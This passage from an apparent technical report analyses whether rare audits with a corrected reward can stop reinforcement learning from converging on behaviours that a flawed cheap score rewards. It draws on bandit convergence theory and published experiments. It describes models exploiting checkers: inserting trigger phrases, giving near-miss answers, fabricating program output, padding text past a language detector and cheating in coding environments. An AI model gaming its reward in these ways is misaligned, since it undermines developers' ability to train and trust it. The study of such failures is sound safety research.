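| 0.0001 | 8 | 0.09 | 92% | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 8 | 0.87 | 42% | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| 0.001 | 64 | 6.9 | 0.1% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 512 | 55 | about 0 | 2.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 8.7 | 0.02% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 43 | about 0 | 2.2 | 0.55 |

The outcome depends almost entirely on ρN, the expected number of audits per step. A larger ρN also makes overshooting less likely, because each audit has a weight of 1/(ρN) in the batch and so changes the policy less. At the 5% rate in Wang's arithmetic runs, even eight outputs per step would provide about 43 audits before A reached 99%.

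A smaller step size also helps. With η = 0.1, A needs about 1,080 steps to reach 99%. The expected number of audits is ten times higher and each audit moves the policy a tenth as far, but this requires ten times as much training.

Choosing N is the hard part of applying the table. Li and colleagues generated 256 outputs per step, and Zhu and colleagues generated 8,192, eight for each of 1,024 problems. If A is a trick that works on every problem, such as overwriting the test function, an audit on any problem counts against it, so N is the whole batch. If A is a specific wrong answer to one problem, N is closer to eight. Zhu and colleagues' training set had 7,500 problems, so each problem's eight outputs would be generated only about once every seven steps.

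### What the averaged calculation omits

The calculation replaces random updates with their averages until an audit arrives. In the first step the average change in u is 0.25, but chance differences in the number of A and B outputs give it a standard deviation of 0.27. With two behaviours, the policy usually recovers from this because the average drift always points the same way. Lattimore shows that with more than two, noise can make the policy favour one of two good behaviours, effectively at random, while it is still eliminating the bad ones. By the time only those two are left, the better one may already be very unlikely. Walton (2020), in *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems*, adds that too large a learning rate can prevent the policy from converging. Both results concern ordinary reward noise, and a reward that is occasionally −999 is much noisier.

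The missing reference level matters more. Most training algorithms subtract the batch or group average, and Chung and colleagues show that the choice of reference level changes how quickly a policy commits to what it samples. It also changes the effect of an audit. If A's probability is 99% and the expert audits one A in a group of eight, there is a 93% chance that the other seven are also A. In that case the eight advantages sum to zero and all apply to A, so the audit doesn't change A's probability. (In a language model the eight texts would differ, and the audit would mostly shift probability between versions of A.) If one of the eight is B, the audit lowers u by about 31. Corrections are therefore rarer and larger than in the simple example.

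Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, also removes the large jumps, because it limits the caught output's advantage. Li and colleagues show that with a large correction, every other output in the group gets nearly the same small positive advantage, including the wrong ones that the expert did not check. For a group of seven As and one B, an audit of A lowers u by only 0.09, while the same group without an audit raises it by 0.62. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of a whole update, has a similar effect. If the cap is near the size of an ordinary update, an audited step can offset roughly one of the 125 unaudited steps that precede it.

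Finally, the calculation gives each behaviour its own logit, whereas a real model's outputs share parameters. Zhang and colleagues ran experiments on distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's token-by-token scores. When an update covered only one sampled token, that token moved in the direction of its advantage almost every time. In ordinary training updates it did so only about half the time, because updates at other positions changed the same parameters. In one batch, the end-of-text token had an advantage of −22.5 and accounted for 32% of the influence that positions had on one another. Through the same shared parameters, an audit weighted by 1,000 could easily change outputs that the expert never judged.

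Shared parameters can also change which behaviour wins under a pass/fail check. Moya and colleagues give a formula for the share of wrong answers among those that pass. If one right, one wrong and one failing behaviour each have their own logit, the formula implies that wrong answers gain share only if they already make up more than half of the passes. In a network with shared parameters, learning to pass by the right method may also make the wrong method more likely, and wrong answers can then take over even if they start as a minority of the passes.

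## Why a correct expected gradient can lead to the wrong policy

The corrected reward makes the average update right, but a training run follows one random sequence of updates, and the algorithm affects whether that sequence ends at the best policy. The algorithms that learn fastest from exact gradients are the ones that can get stuck on a worse policy when gradients are estimated from samples.

Most of the theory concerns *bandits*. In a bandit, a policy repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of behaviours and receives a reward, and its choices don't affect which options are available next. A single prompt with a few possible kinds of answer roughly fits this.

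### Exact gradients

If the algorithm knows the true reward of every behaviour, it can calculate the expected update exactly. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the ordinary policy gradient then reaches the best policy, and that the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. For bandits, *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* bounds the shortfall by 5/(c²t) at a step size of 0.4, where c is the lowest probability of the best behaviour during training. The shortfall cannot shrink faster than 1/t, because updates get smaller as the policy becomes deterministic.

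The natural policy gradient lacks this fading factor, and its shortfall shrinks exponentially. In the two-behaviour example, with a true gap of 1 and a step size of 1, the ordinary gradient takes 54 steps to raise the right behaviour from 50% to 99%, and 506 steps to raise it from 50% to 99.9%. The natural gradient takes about five steps to reach 99% and seven to reach 99.9%. A third method, which divides each gradient by its length, also converges exponentially fast.

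### What sampling changes

In practice the algorithm receives rewards only for the behaviours it samples. It can still estimate every behaviour's reward without bias by dividing the sampled behaviour a's reward r by its probability π(a) and setting the estimates for all other behaviours to zero. A natural gradient step then adds η · r/π(a) to the logit of a, where η is the step size. If all rewards are positive, any behaviour the policy samples becomes more likely, even if it is bad.

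Chung and colleagues ran this method on two behaviours with fixed rewards of 1 and 0. Their reference level of −1 gives both behaviours a positive advantage (2 and 1). They trained 100 policies for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that ended on the worse behaviour rose with the step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

The proof that a run can fail permanently uses an infinite product. Let p be the probability of the better behaviour and α the step size. Each time the policy picks the worse behaviour, the log-odds of the better one fall by α/(1 − p), which is at least α, so p shrinks exponentially during an unbroken series of bad picks. The chance that the series never ends is the product of (1 − p) over all steps. Starting from p = 0.5 with α = 1, the factors are 0.5, 0.881, 0.958, 0.985, 0.994 and so on. Their product converges to about 0.41, so about 41% of such runs would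 never try the better behaviour. With α = 0.1 the figure is about 0.2%, though other runs can fail after a few good picks.

The expected update is correct at every policy, including those late in a failing run, because it always raises the log-odds of the better behaviour by exactly α. When p is one in a million, however, that average depends almost entirely on a one-in-a-million chance of an increase of two million α, which happens only if the run draws the better behaviour.

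### The reference level

The variance of the updates does not fully explain these failures, because reference levels that produce exactly the same variance can lead to different policies. Chung and colleagues showed this with three behaviours that had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and initial probabilities of 0.6%, 12% and 88%. For any policy, one reference level minimises the variance, and moving it up or down by the same amount increases the variance equally. With the level 0.5 above the minimum-variance point, all 15 runs reached the best behaviour. With the level 0.5 below it, policies quickly became deterministic, and some settled on the behaviour worth 0.7.

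A low reference level gives most sampled behaviours a positive advantage, so the policy tends to repeat them. Raising the level makes most advantages negative, which pushes the policy to keep trying alternatives. Some runs failed even with the minimum-variance level, because it can lie below 0.7, the reward for the second-best behaviour, and sampling that behaviour then reinforces it. A level between 0.7 and 1 gives only the best behaviour a positive advantage. Chung and colleagues prove that such a level leads to the best policy with probability 1, despite its higher variance.

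The same pattern appeared in a multi-step task where an agent had to cross a grid of four rooms and pass two lesser goals to reach the best one. Lower reference levels made policy entropy fall faster and left agents with worse policies. At the lowest level, the agents got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher levels gave better results and higher entropy, but the policies did not fully converge.

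The policy's own average reward is a more practical reference level. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2022) proves that subtracting it from the reward restores convergence with probability 1 for the natural gradient, even with noisy rewards. The variance remains unbounded, so the benefit must come from less aggressive updates. For noisy rewards, the proof requires a step size that shrinks with the probability of the sampled behaviour and depends on that behaviour's true expected reward, which a developer who relies on rare audits does not know.

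Subtracting the running average reward can also slow learning when the policy starts badly. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) simulated ten behaviours and gave the best one a starting probability of 2% or 3%. The ordinary gradient learned more slowly with the average subtracted. The policy mostly chose an inferior behaviour, so the average stayed close to that behaviour's reward, and the best behaviour was reinforced less each time it was chosen.

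Changing the reference level cannot correct a wrong score. If the proxy score gives the wrong behaviour 1 and the right one 0.5, a reference level of 0.75 makes every unaudited update favour the wrong behaviour, whichever of the two the policy samples. A reference level between the two scores guarantees success when the rewards are true, but here it ensures that the policy moves steadily toward the wrong behaviour until an audit arrives.

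### The committal rate

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* turns the infinite-product argument into a general test. Imagine that an algorithm samples only behaviour a from the start. Its *committal rate* on a measures how quickly π(a) then approaches 1:

κ(a) = sup{α ≥ 0 : t^α · (1 − π_t(a)) stays bounded as t → ∞}

Here α is an exponent, not a step size. If the total probability of all other behaviours shrinks like 1/t², the committal rate is 2. The rate is infinite if that probability shrinks exponentially, and 0 if π(a) never approaches 1.

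A committal rate above 1 on an inferior behaviour allows permanent failure. The chance of sampling a at every step is the product of the probabilities π_t(a), and this product is positive if the leftover probabilities add up to a finite number. For example, the product of (1 − 1/t²) from t = 2 onwards is exactly 1/2, so half of all runs would never try anything else. With 1/t in place of 1/t², the product up to step T is

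(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) ··· (1 − 1/T) = 1/T

which goes to zero, so every run eventually tries something else.

The ordinary softmax gradient has a committal rate of 1. With two behaviours and no reference level, each sample of a raises its log-odds by 2ηr(1 − π(a)), so after t samples of a the remaining probability, 1 − π(a), shrinks like 1/(2ηrt). Under the natural gradient, each sample raises the log-odds by at least ηr, so the remaining probability shrinks exponentially and the rate is infinite. Dividing the gradient by its length also gives an infinite rate.

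These values lead to a trade-off between speed and certainty. Converging on the best behaviour faster than 1/t requires a committal rate above 1 on that behaviour. An algorithm that cannot yet tell good behaviours from bad ones will usually commit to some inferior behaviour at the same rate, and can then fail permanently. The theorem covers algorithms with equal rates on the best behaviour and at least one inferior one, provided that repeatedly sampling the best behaviour makes it at least as likely as any other sequence of samples would. Such an algorithm can converge to the best policy with probability 1, or have some chance of converging faster than 1/t, but not both. The reference level between the two highest rewards avoids the trade-off only by using knowledge of the rewards.

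The paper uses this result to explain why PPO and similar methods, which build on the natural gradient, give such different results with different random seeds. Repeated independent runs, a remedy discussed later, make use of the same randomness. A low committal rate is necessary for guaranteed success but not sufficient, since an algorithm that never updates has a rate of zero and learns nothing.

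The committal rate test is incomplete when the score is wrong, as GRPO shows. GRPO gives zero advantage when all scores in a group are equal, so its committal rate on a behaviour with a fixed score is 0, and sampling that behaviour repeatedly cannot make the policy commit to it. GRPO still loses the right behaviour if the unaudited score favours a wrong one, because each unaudited group that contains both makes the right one less likely.

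### Which assumptions rare audits break

The committal-rate theorems assume a bandit problem, positive, noise-free rewards, and *on-policy* sampling, in which the policy being trained generates the outputs. Language-model training is approximately on-policy, except when it reuses batches. The bandit assumption is less accurate, because prompts share parameters and agents act over many steps.

Rare audits break the theorems' two assumptions about rewards, since the corrected reward R₂ of the same wrong program can be +1 or −999, depending on whether it is audited. Until the first audit, the theorems still apply, with the cheap score in place of the true reward. After that, the proof of permanent failure no longer covers a behaviour that the cheap score overrates. The chance that t samples of that behaviour all go unaudited is (1 − ρ)^t, which goes to zero as t grows, so a policy that keeps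 repeating it will eventually be penalised.

The proof still applies to inferior behaviours that the quick test scores correctly. Suppose the quick test and the expert both give one program 0.6, and a better program deserves 1. Auditing the first program changes nothing, because there is no error to correct. The natural gradient without a reference level can then settle permanently on the first program, at any audit rate.

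### Convergence with probability 1

The ordinary gradient has much stronger guarantees, which also allow noisy and negative rewards. Mei and colleagues prove that it converges to the best behaviour with probability 1 at a small constant step size. Optimisation theory normally requires the step size to shrink over time, because noise would otherwise outweigh progress near the end. Here the noise shrinks anyway, because the factor that shrinks the ordinary gradient near a deterministic policy also shrinks the random part of each update.

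*Small steps no more* extends the result to every constant step size, however large. The proof has three steps:

1. The policy samples at least two behaviours infinitely often. If it sampled only one infinitely often, the probabilities of the others would add up to a finite number, and all the logits would stay bounded. Every behaviour would then keep some minimum probability, and the policy would sample them all infinitely often, which is a contradiction.
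2. The best behaviour is among those sampled infinitely often. Suppose it were not. Its logit would then stay bounded. Of the behaviours that the policy does keep sampling, the worst would eventually score below the policy's average, so its logit could not grow without limit. The ratio of its probability to that of the best behaviour would therefore stay bounded. But that ratio must be unbounded if the policy samples one infinitely often and the other only finitely often.
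3. The worst of the remaining behaviours loses probability relative to the best. Once it is negligible, the same argument applies to the next worst, and so on until only the best is left.

The theorem is the strongest reply to the worry about rare audits. It applies at any fixed audit rate because the corrected reward is bounded and has the right average. It holds even if audits begin late, because the proof does not depend on the starting policy.

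The theorem requires every behaviour to have a different true reward. Pass/fail judgements violate this because all wrong answers have a true reward of zero, like A and C in the three-behaviour example. The result probably also holds with ties, but the proof does not cover them. The proof also assumes a separate logit for each behaviour and an unbiased update. GRPO's update is biased because it divides by the standard deviation.

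### Eventual convergence and the training budget

Convergence with probability 1 does not limit how long convergence takes. Suppose a policy chooses between two behaviours, produces one output per step, and is trained with the ordinary gradient and no reference level. The inferior behaviour always earns a reward of 1, and each behaviour starts with a probability of 50%. The chance that the policy has never tried the better behaviour after 10,000 steps is 0.5% at a step size of 1 and 45% at a step size of 10. After a million steps, the figures are 0.05% and 36%. Both approach zero, but at a step size of 10 the chance falls below 1% only after about 10^37 steps.

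Simulations in *Small steps no more* show the same problem. With four behaviours, all ten runs converged quickly at step sizes of 1 and 10. After a million steps, one run in ten was still far from the best policy at a step size of 100, and three in ten were at a step size of 1,000. The runs that succeeded at these large step sizes ended much closer to the optimum than the runs at small step sizes. Weighting audits by 1/ρ has a similar effect to a large step size, because a reward of 1,000 moves the logits as far as a reward of 1 with a step size 1,000 times larger.

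In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) measured how failures depend on the step size. Each of the two behaviours gave a reward of +1 or −1 at random, with an average of 0.1 for the better one and 0 for the other. They ran 10,000 simulations at each step size and counted a run as failed if it did worse than choosing at random.

| Step size | Failed after 5,000 steps | After 10,000 | After 20,000 |
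|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 17.6% | 15.5% |

Quadrupling the length of the run removed more than 90% of the failures at the smallest step size, but only about a fifth at the largest. For two behaviours, Baudry and colleagues prove that the critical step size is close to the gap in reward, which is 0.1 here. With smaller steps, the total reward lost to wrong choices grows only logarithmically with time. With larger steps, it can grow as a power of time, because an early series of unlucky rewards can make the better behaviour so rare that the policy does not try it again within the run.

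The step size must be smaller when there are more behaviours. In the case Lattimore analyses, with two good behaviours and many bad ones, it must be at most of the order of the squared gap between the two good ones. If they differ by 0.1, the limit is of the order of 0.01. With a larger step size, the policy can lose a constant fraction of that gap at every step, even over a very long run. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves that a step size within this limit, up to logarithmic factors, is small enough for ordinary step-by-step training. He suggests raising the step size once the best behaviour has pulled ahead, but the algorithm cannot directly observe when that has happened.

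Slow convergence does not require any noise. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, study the ordinary gradient with exact updates and a policy that starts with equal probabilities. Their problem is a chain of situations, called states, with at most three actions in each, and rewards that depend on later actions. The time a state needs to converge is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the next in this sequence takes about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. The total number of steps is at least

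(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

where |S| is the number of states, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) attributes the delay to the near-zero probability of the best action. With exact updates, the natural gradient avoids this explosion.

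Li, Wei and colleagues deliberately constructed this worst case, so it does not predict how long a typical run takes. It is consistent with the proofs of convergence, because a run can be guaranteed to succeed eventually and still need longer than any developer could train. The result matters most for agents that take many actions before receiving a reward, and least for models that give a single answer, which is closer to a bandit problem.

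For a bandit with rare audits, the guarantees are much more demanding under some proofs than others. In the two-behaviour example with one output in 1,000 audited, the step size in the proof by Mei and colleagues is about 9 × 10^−12. That is a billion times smaller than with every output audited, because the step size shrinks with the cube of the largest possible reward. Their bound on the shortfall is uninformative until the policy has produced about 9 × 10^11 outputs, 170,000 times as many as in DeepSeek-AI's run.

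The analysis by Baudry and colleagues is far more encouraging because it depends on the average squared reward instead of the largest one. Rescaling the corrected reward to fit their assumptions gives a step-size limit of about 0.0006 per output, compared with 0.63 under full auditing. The earlier hand calculation used a step size of 1 averaged over eight outputs, which is about 200 times too large. At half the limit, the average update raises the right behaviour from 50% to 99% in about 170,000 outputs, or 3% of a run of 5.3 million, and the expert would audit about 170 of them.

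The starting point matters much more than this total suggests. The proof also gives an upper bound on how long the policy is expected to stay near the wrong behaviour, and this bound is proportional to the initial odds favouring that behaviour. At half the maximum step size, the bound is about 2,600 outputs if the two behaviours start out equally likely. If the wrong behaviour already has a probability of 99.9% when audits begin, the bound is 2.6 million outputs, or about half the run.

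## How quickly language models settle on a wrong cheap score

If audits start late, the policy already favours the wrong behaviour, so the time available to start them depends on how fast a model settles when nobody corrects the cheap score. In published training runs, this took from about 20 to about 1,000 steps, and some models never settled on a wrong behaviour. Much of the difference comes from the kind of error in the score.

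### Random errors

A checker that errs at random does the least harm. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat each prompt as a bandit whose behaviours are the few typical ways of answering it, some right and some wrong. The checker accepts a right answer with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and a wrong answer with probability FPR (the false-positive rate). Their analysis turns on the difference:

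J = TPR − FPR

A perfect checker has J = 1, a coin flip has J = 0, and a checker with negative J accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. On average a right answer scores J more than a wrong one, and GRPO divides this gap by the standard deviation of the scores, σ. With one right and one wrong way to answer, the probability p of a wrong answer then changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

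where η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) comes from the policy gradient and the other from converting a change in the logit into a change in probability. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides where training ends up. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, and a noisier checker only makes this slower. Rad and colleagues put the cost of J = 0.5 at roughly twice as many steps.

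They tested this by training the model Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 steps, flipping unit test results at random. The model solved 12.8% of held-out problems before training. After training, it solved 20.8% with no flips, 18.6% at J = 0.7, 13.4% at J = 0 and 0.2% at J = −0.1. These results confirm that the sign of J matters. They are weaker evidence that noise leaves the end point unchanged, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped.

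At J = 0.3, wrongly accepting answers did more damage than wrongly rejecting them (14.6% against 16.0%). The formula helps explain why. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, σ is 0.44 when the checker accepts 70% of wrong answers and 0.19 when it rejects 70% of right ones, so learning starts more than twice as fast in the second case.

The result depends on the errors being random. The earlier coding model solves the task with probability 0.1, games the quick test with probability 0.7 and fails it with probability 0.2. The quick test accepts every right answer and 78% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.22. If the test accepted a random 78% of wrong answers, they should die out, and one expected update with a step size of 0.1 would raise the probability of solving the task from 0.1000 to 0.1003. But the test accepts every answer that games it and none of the failures, so the same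 update, as calculated earlier, lowers that probability to 0.0995. As gaming spreads, the false-positive rate climbs toward 1 and J falls toward zero. Rad and colleagues note that error rates may drift during training, but they ran experiments only with fixed ones.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied checker errors that a model can learn to exploit. The models added and subtracted decimal numbers in problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answers, so the researchers could plant a specific flaw in the checker and still measure true accuracy at every step. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with 256 outputs per step, four for each of 64 new problems.

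One flaw was accepting wrong answers within a fixed percentage of the right one. Another was accepting any output that contained a particular word, whatever its answer.

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, final accuracy (%) | OLMo3-7B, final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
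| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When near-misses counted as correct, the false-positive rate approached 1 by about step 50. Nearly every output then scored 1, so GRPO gave most groups an advantage of zero and learning stalled. The models had still become much more accurate than at the start, because finding a close answer takes most of the same arithmetic as finding the exact one.

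The two trigger words affected accuracy very differently. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution. Their arithmetic stayed mostly correct, but the reward put little pressure on them to improve. Models rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like a Python program and, with no way to run it, made up the output. This replaced the step-by-step working that had produced right answers, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

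Both patterns held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model. The near-miss result was less robust. The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could already produce close answers, and its accuracy collapsed when near-misses were accepted at every tolerance tested except 0.01%.

### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

Egashira and colleagues show that a checker's error rate on the untrained model, which a developer might use to reject inaccurate checkers, can rank checkers in the wrong order. They halved the near-miss range so that it covered only answers above the right one, or only answers below it. The new checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers at the start, yet the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo3-7B. This is probably because a one-sided range teaches the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

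At the other extreme, they built a checker that rejected every answer written in English. It rejected nearly all right answers at first, but this only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to pad its answers with repeated words that got past the language detector. When a checker rejects right answers, training still rewards the model for finding other right answers that pass, but a checker that accepts wrong answers removes the incentive to be right.

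For trigger phrases, two quantities together did better than the error rate. One is how often the phrase appears before training. The other is the phrase's *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) Σ A*(y), summed over the outputs y in S_t

Here S_t is the set of outputs containing phrase t, and A* is the advantage calculated from true correctness. Egashira and colleagues trained a separate OLMo model for each of 51 three-word phrases. Four of them show the pattern:

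| Phrase that the checker always accepts | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The phrase "Reason step by" was common and correlated with wrong answers, and the model ended up repeating its own instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" correlated with wrong answers about as strongly but was half as common, and right answers without it became dominant before the model could learn to rely on it. "Add the first" was even rarer but did more harm, because it appeared in good solutions and spread along with them.

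Conditional advantage is hard to estimate when audits are rare. It depends on true correctness, so estimating it for a behaviour that makes up 5% of outputs takes many audits before training begins. The developer must also know which behaviour to examine, and Egashira and colleagues knew because they had planted it.

The instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw had no effect on it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar result in an environment with an exploitable proxy reward, where only two of eight models learned the exploit during reinforcement learning. But when the remaining models were first fine-tuned on data that included some cheating, they learned the exploit within 100 steps, and two of them reached cheating rates of 80–90% during training. All of them had started reinforcement learning with a cheating rate near zero. A low starting rate is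 therefore only mildly reassuring, because a spot check before training could easily miss the difference between a model that will find the exploit and one that won't.

Forecasts work better when they include the training dynamics. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of cheating as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs cheat. It fits a simulator of how rewarded behaviours spread to a few completed training runs, then uses it to predict the onset for a new run before that run starts. The median error on coding tasks was 11.3%. A developer could use such a forecast to decide when audits must begin, but would need data from a few similar runs in which cheating had already taken hold.

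### Scores that a model gives itself

*Majority voting* scores a model's answers without a checker. The model answers a problem several times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied this and four other rewards based on a model's own confidence. Most of the runs trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight answers to each of 64 problems per step.

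At first, training on majority votes worked as well as training on the true answers, and sometimes better. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy on held-out problems fell. Majority voting helps early because it reinforces the model's most common answer, which is often right, but it also reinforces that answer when it is wrong. He and colleagues prove that if the most common answer never changes, the policy converges on whichever answer led at the start. When they trained on 25 problems one at a time with a related confidence reward, the model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three.

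They attribute the timing of the collapse to the model's prior, meaning how well its initial confidence matches correctness, rather than to engineering choices. The model certainly matters. Under majority voting, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of the Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed stable throughout. But their own tuning moved the date for a single model about as far:

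- Making 64 small updates from each batch instead of one led to collapse within 20 steps.
- With 32 answers per problem the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With eight or fewer it lasted a full pass through the data.
- A penalty for moving away from the original model bought only about 40 steps.
- The most stable combination of settings lasted about 1,000 steps.

The first of these matters most for audits. The fast run's 20 steps of 64 updates each make 1,280 updates, at least as many as the most stable run would have made at one update per step. The fast run therefore did not settle early when measured in updates. But it generated only about a fiftieth as many outputs before settling, and auditors can only sample outputs.

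He and colleagues conclude that all of these rewards eventually fail, but in an appendix experiment that varied the number of answers per problem, one of them never led to collapse. This reward, *self-certainty*, is higher when the model's next-token probabilities are far from uniform. It didn't lead to much improvement either. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer failed by producing very short answers, and rewarding low entropy per token failed by producing repetition.

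The number of training problems also mattered. Over 600 steps, models trained on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while models trained on 512 or more collapsed. In one run, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps the model had converged prematurely, with a wrong majority answer on all 32, yet its accuracy on other problems still improved.

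### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

It seems odd that more data should be more dangerous. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains it with a model simple enough to solve. Each of N problems has two possible answers, and the logit for problem i is

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ is the strength of the sharing. In a language model, v could be a preference for some format or some favourite number. The policy answers each problem three times and rewards the majority. If p is the probability of one of the answers, the expected push on its logit is

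F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

which always favours the answer that is already ahead.

Training updates u_i only when problem i comes up, so with more problems the policy takes longer to become confident on each one, while the shared parameter v changes at every step. While the policy is still undecided on most problems, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79, a small chance imbalance in v pushes all the answers the same way, and the voting then amplifies the imbalance. With few problems, the policy becomes confident on each one separately before the imbalance has grown, but with many, the imbalance grows first and the policy gives the same answer to everything.

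In Ding's simulations with λ = 0.1, the changeover to collapse came at about 536 problems. With more problems than that, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50, which is chance level, while the self-assessed reward reached 0.999. At 584 problems, close to the changeover, some runs collapsed and others with identical settings did not. Sampling noise determined which runs collapsed within about the first 100 of 300 passes through the problems, and the outcomes did not change after that.

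A small Transformer trained to compare sums of digits behaved similarly, with accuracy falling from 0.82 to 0.50. When Ding removed the network's shared direction, none of 168 runs collapsed, and adding a strong one back made 335 of 336 collapse. This is good causal evidence for the mechanism, at least in small networks. The theory's quantitative predictions were less reliable. One network that the theory predicted would be stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the match with the threshold that He and colleagues found, somewhere between 128 and 512 problems, is only suggestive.

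### How many audits fit into these times

None of the runs described here included audits, so they measure how quickly a model settles on a wrong score, not whether audits would correct it first. Egashira and colleagues also did runs with periodic true scores, which belong with the evidence on audit timing.

The table converts each deadline into a number of audits by multiplying the number of steps by the outputs per step and the audit rate. Nobody has measured these numbers. The row for the most stable run assumes eight answers per problem.

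| Run | Steps until settled | Outputs per step | Total outputs | Audits at 1 in 10,000 | Audits at 1 in 1,000 | Audits at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, 64 updates per batch | 20 | 512 | 10,240 | 1 | 10 | 102 |
| Arithmetic, near-misses accepted | 50 | 256 | 12,800 | 1.3 | 13 | 128 |
| Majority voting, Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 512 | 20,480 | 2 | 20 | 205 |
| Majority voting, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 200 | 512 | 102,400 | 10 | 102 | 1,024 |
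| Ding's solvable model, 584 problems | 1,825 | 96 | 175,200 | 18 | 175 | 1,752 |
| Majority voting, 32 answers per problem | 180 | 2,048 | 368,640 | 37 | 369 | 3,686 |
| Majority voting, most stable settings | 1,000 | 512 | 512,000 | 51 | 512 | 5,120 |

These deadlines are much later than the one in the two-behaviour example, where the policy reached 99% after 865 outputs, with less than one audit expected by then. Real training runs use larger batches and smaller effective steps, and they produce between 12 and 600 times as many outputs before they settle. If one output in 1,000 were audited, even the fastest run in the table would almost certainly have had a few audits before settling. At one in 10,000, it would have had none about a third of the time.

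Not all of these audits would have been useful, though, because under the corrected reward R₂ an audit changes the reward only if the cheap score was wrong. In the near-miss run, many of the 13 audits would have fallen on right answers, where the score was already correct. GRPO's normalisation would have weakened the rest. In a group of four where the other three outputs pass, a near-miss with a reward of −999 gets the same advantage as an ordinary failing answer. The few useful audits would therefore have had about as much effect as a few ordinary failures among 12,800 outputs.

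It also matters whether the mistake is the same on every problem, as it is with "Certainly". In majority voting, the wrong answer differs from problem to problem, at least until the final stage of collapse. Qwen2.5-1.5B's 200 steps included about 12,800 different problems, so 102 audits could have covered fewer than 1% of them. In Ding's model, each problem produces 300 answers before the outcome is fixed, so at a rate of one audit per 1,000 answers, it has only a 26% chance of being audited at all. Whether the other problems benefit depends on how far a correction generalises, which we can't determine from these runs.

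Missing the deadline does more harm when few outputs are still right. Once nearly every output scores 1, the cheap score has little effect on further training, so it barely counteracts a late audit. In the near-miss and "Certainly" runs, more than half of the outputs were still right at that point, and the probability taken from a penalised output could go to them. After the "python" collapse, only one or two outputs in a hundred were right, so most of that probability would have gone to other wrong answers.

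## Entropy bonuses and their limits

A late audit achieves little when almost none of the outputs are right, so the obvious precaution is to stop the policy from narrowing in the first place. The oldest way to do this adds policy entropy to the objective, so that training maximises

E[r] + βH

where r is the reward, H is the policy entropy, and β sets how much a spread-out policy is worth. The added term is called an *entropy bonus*.

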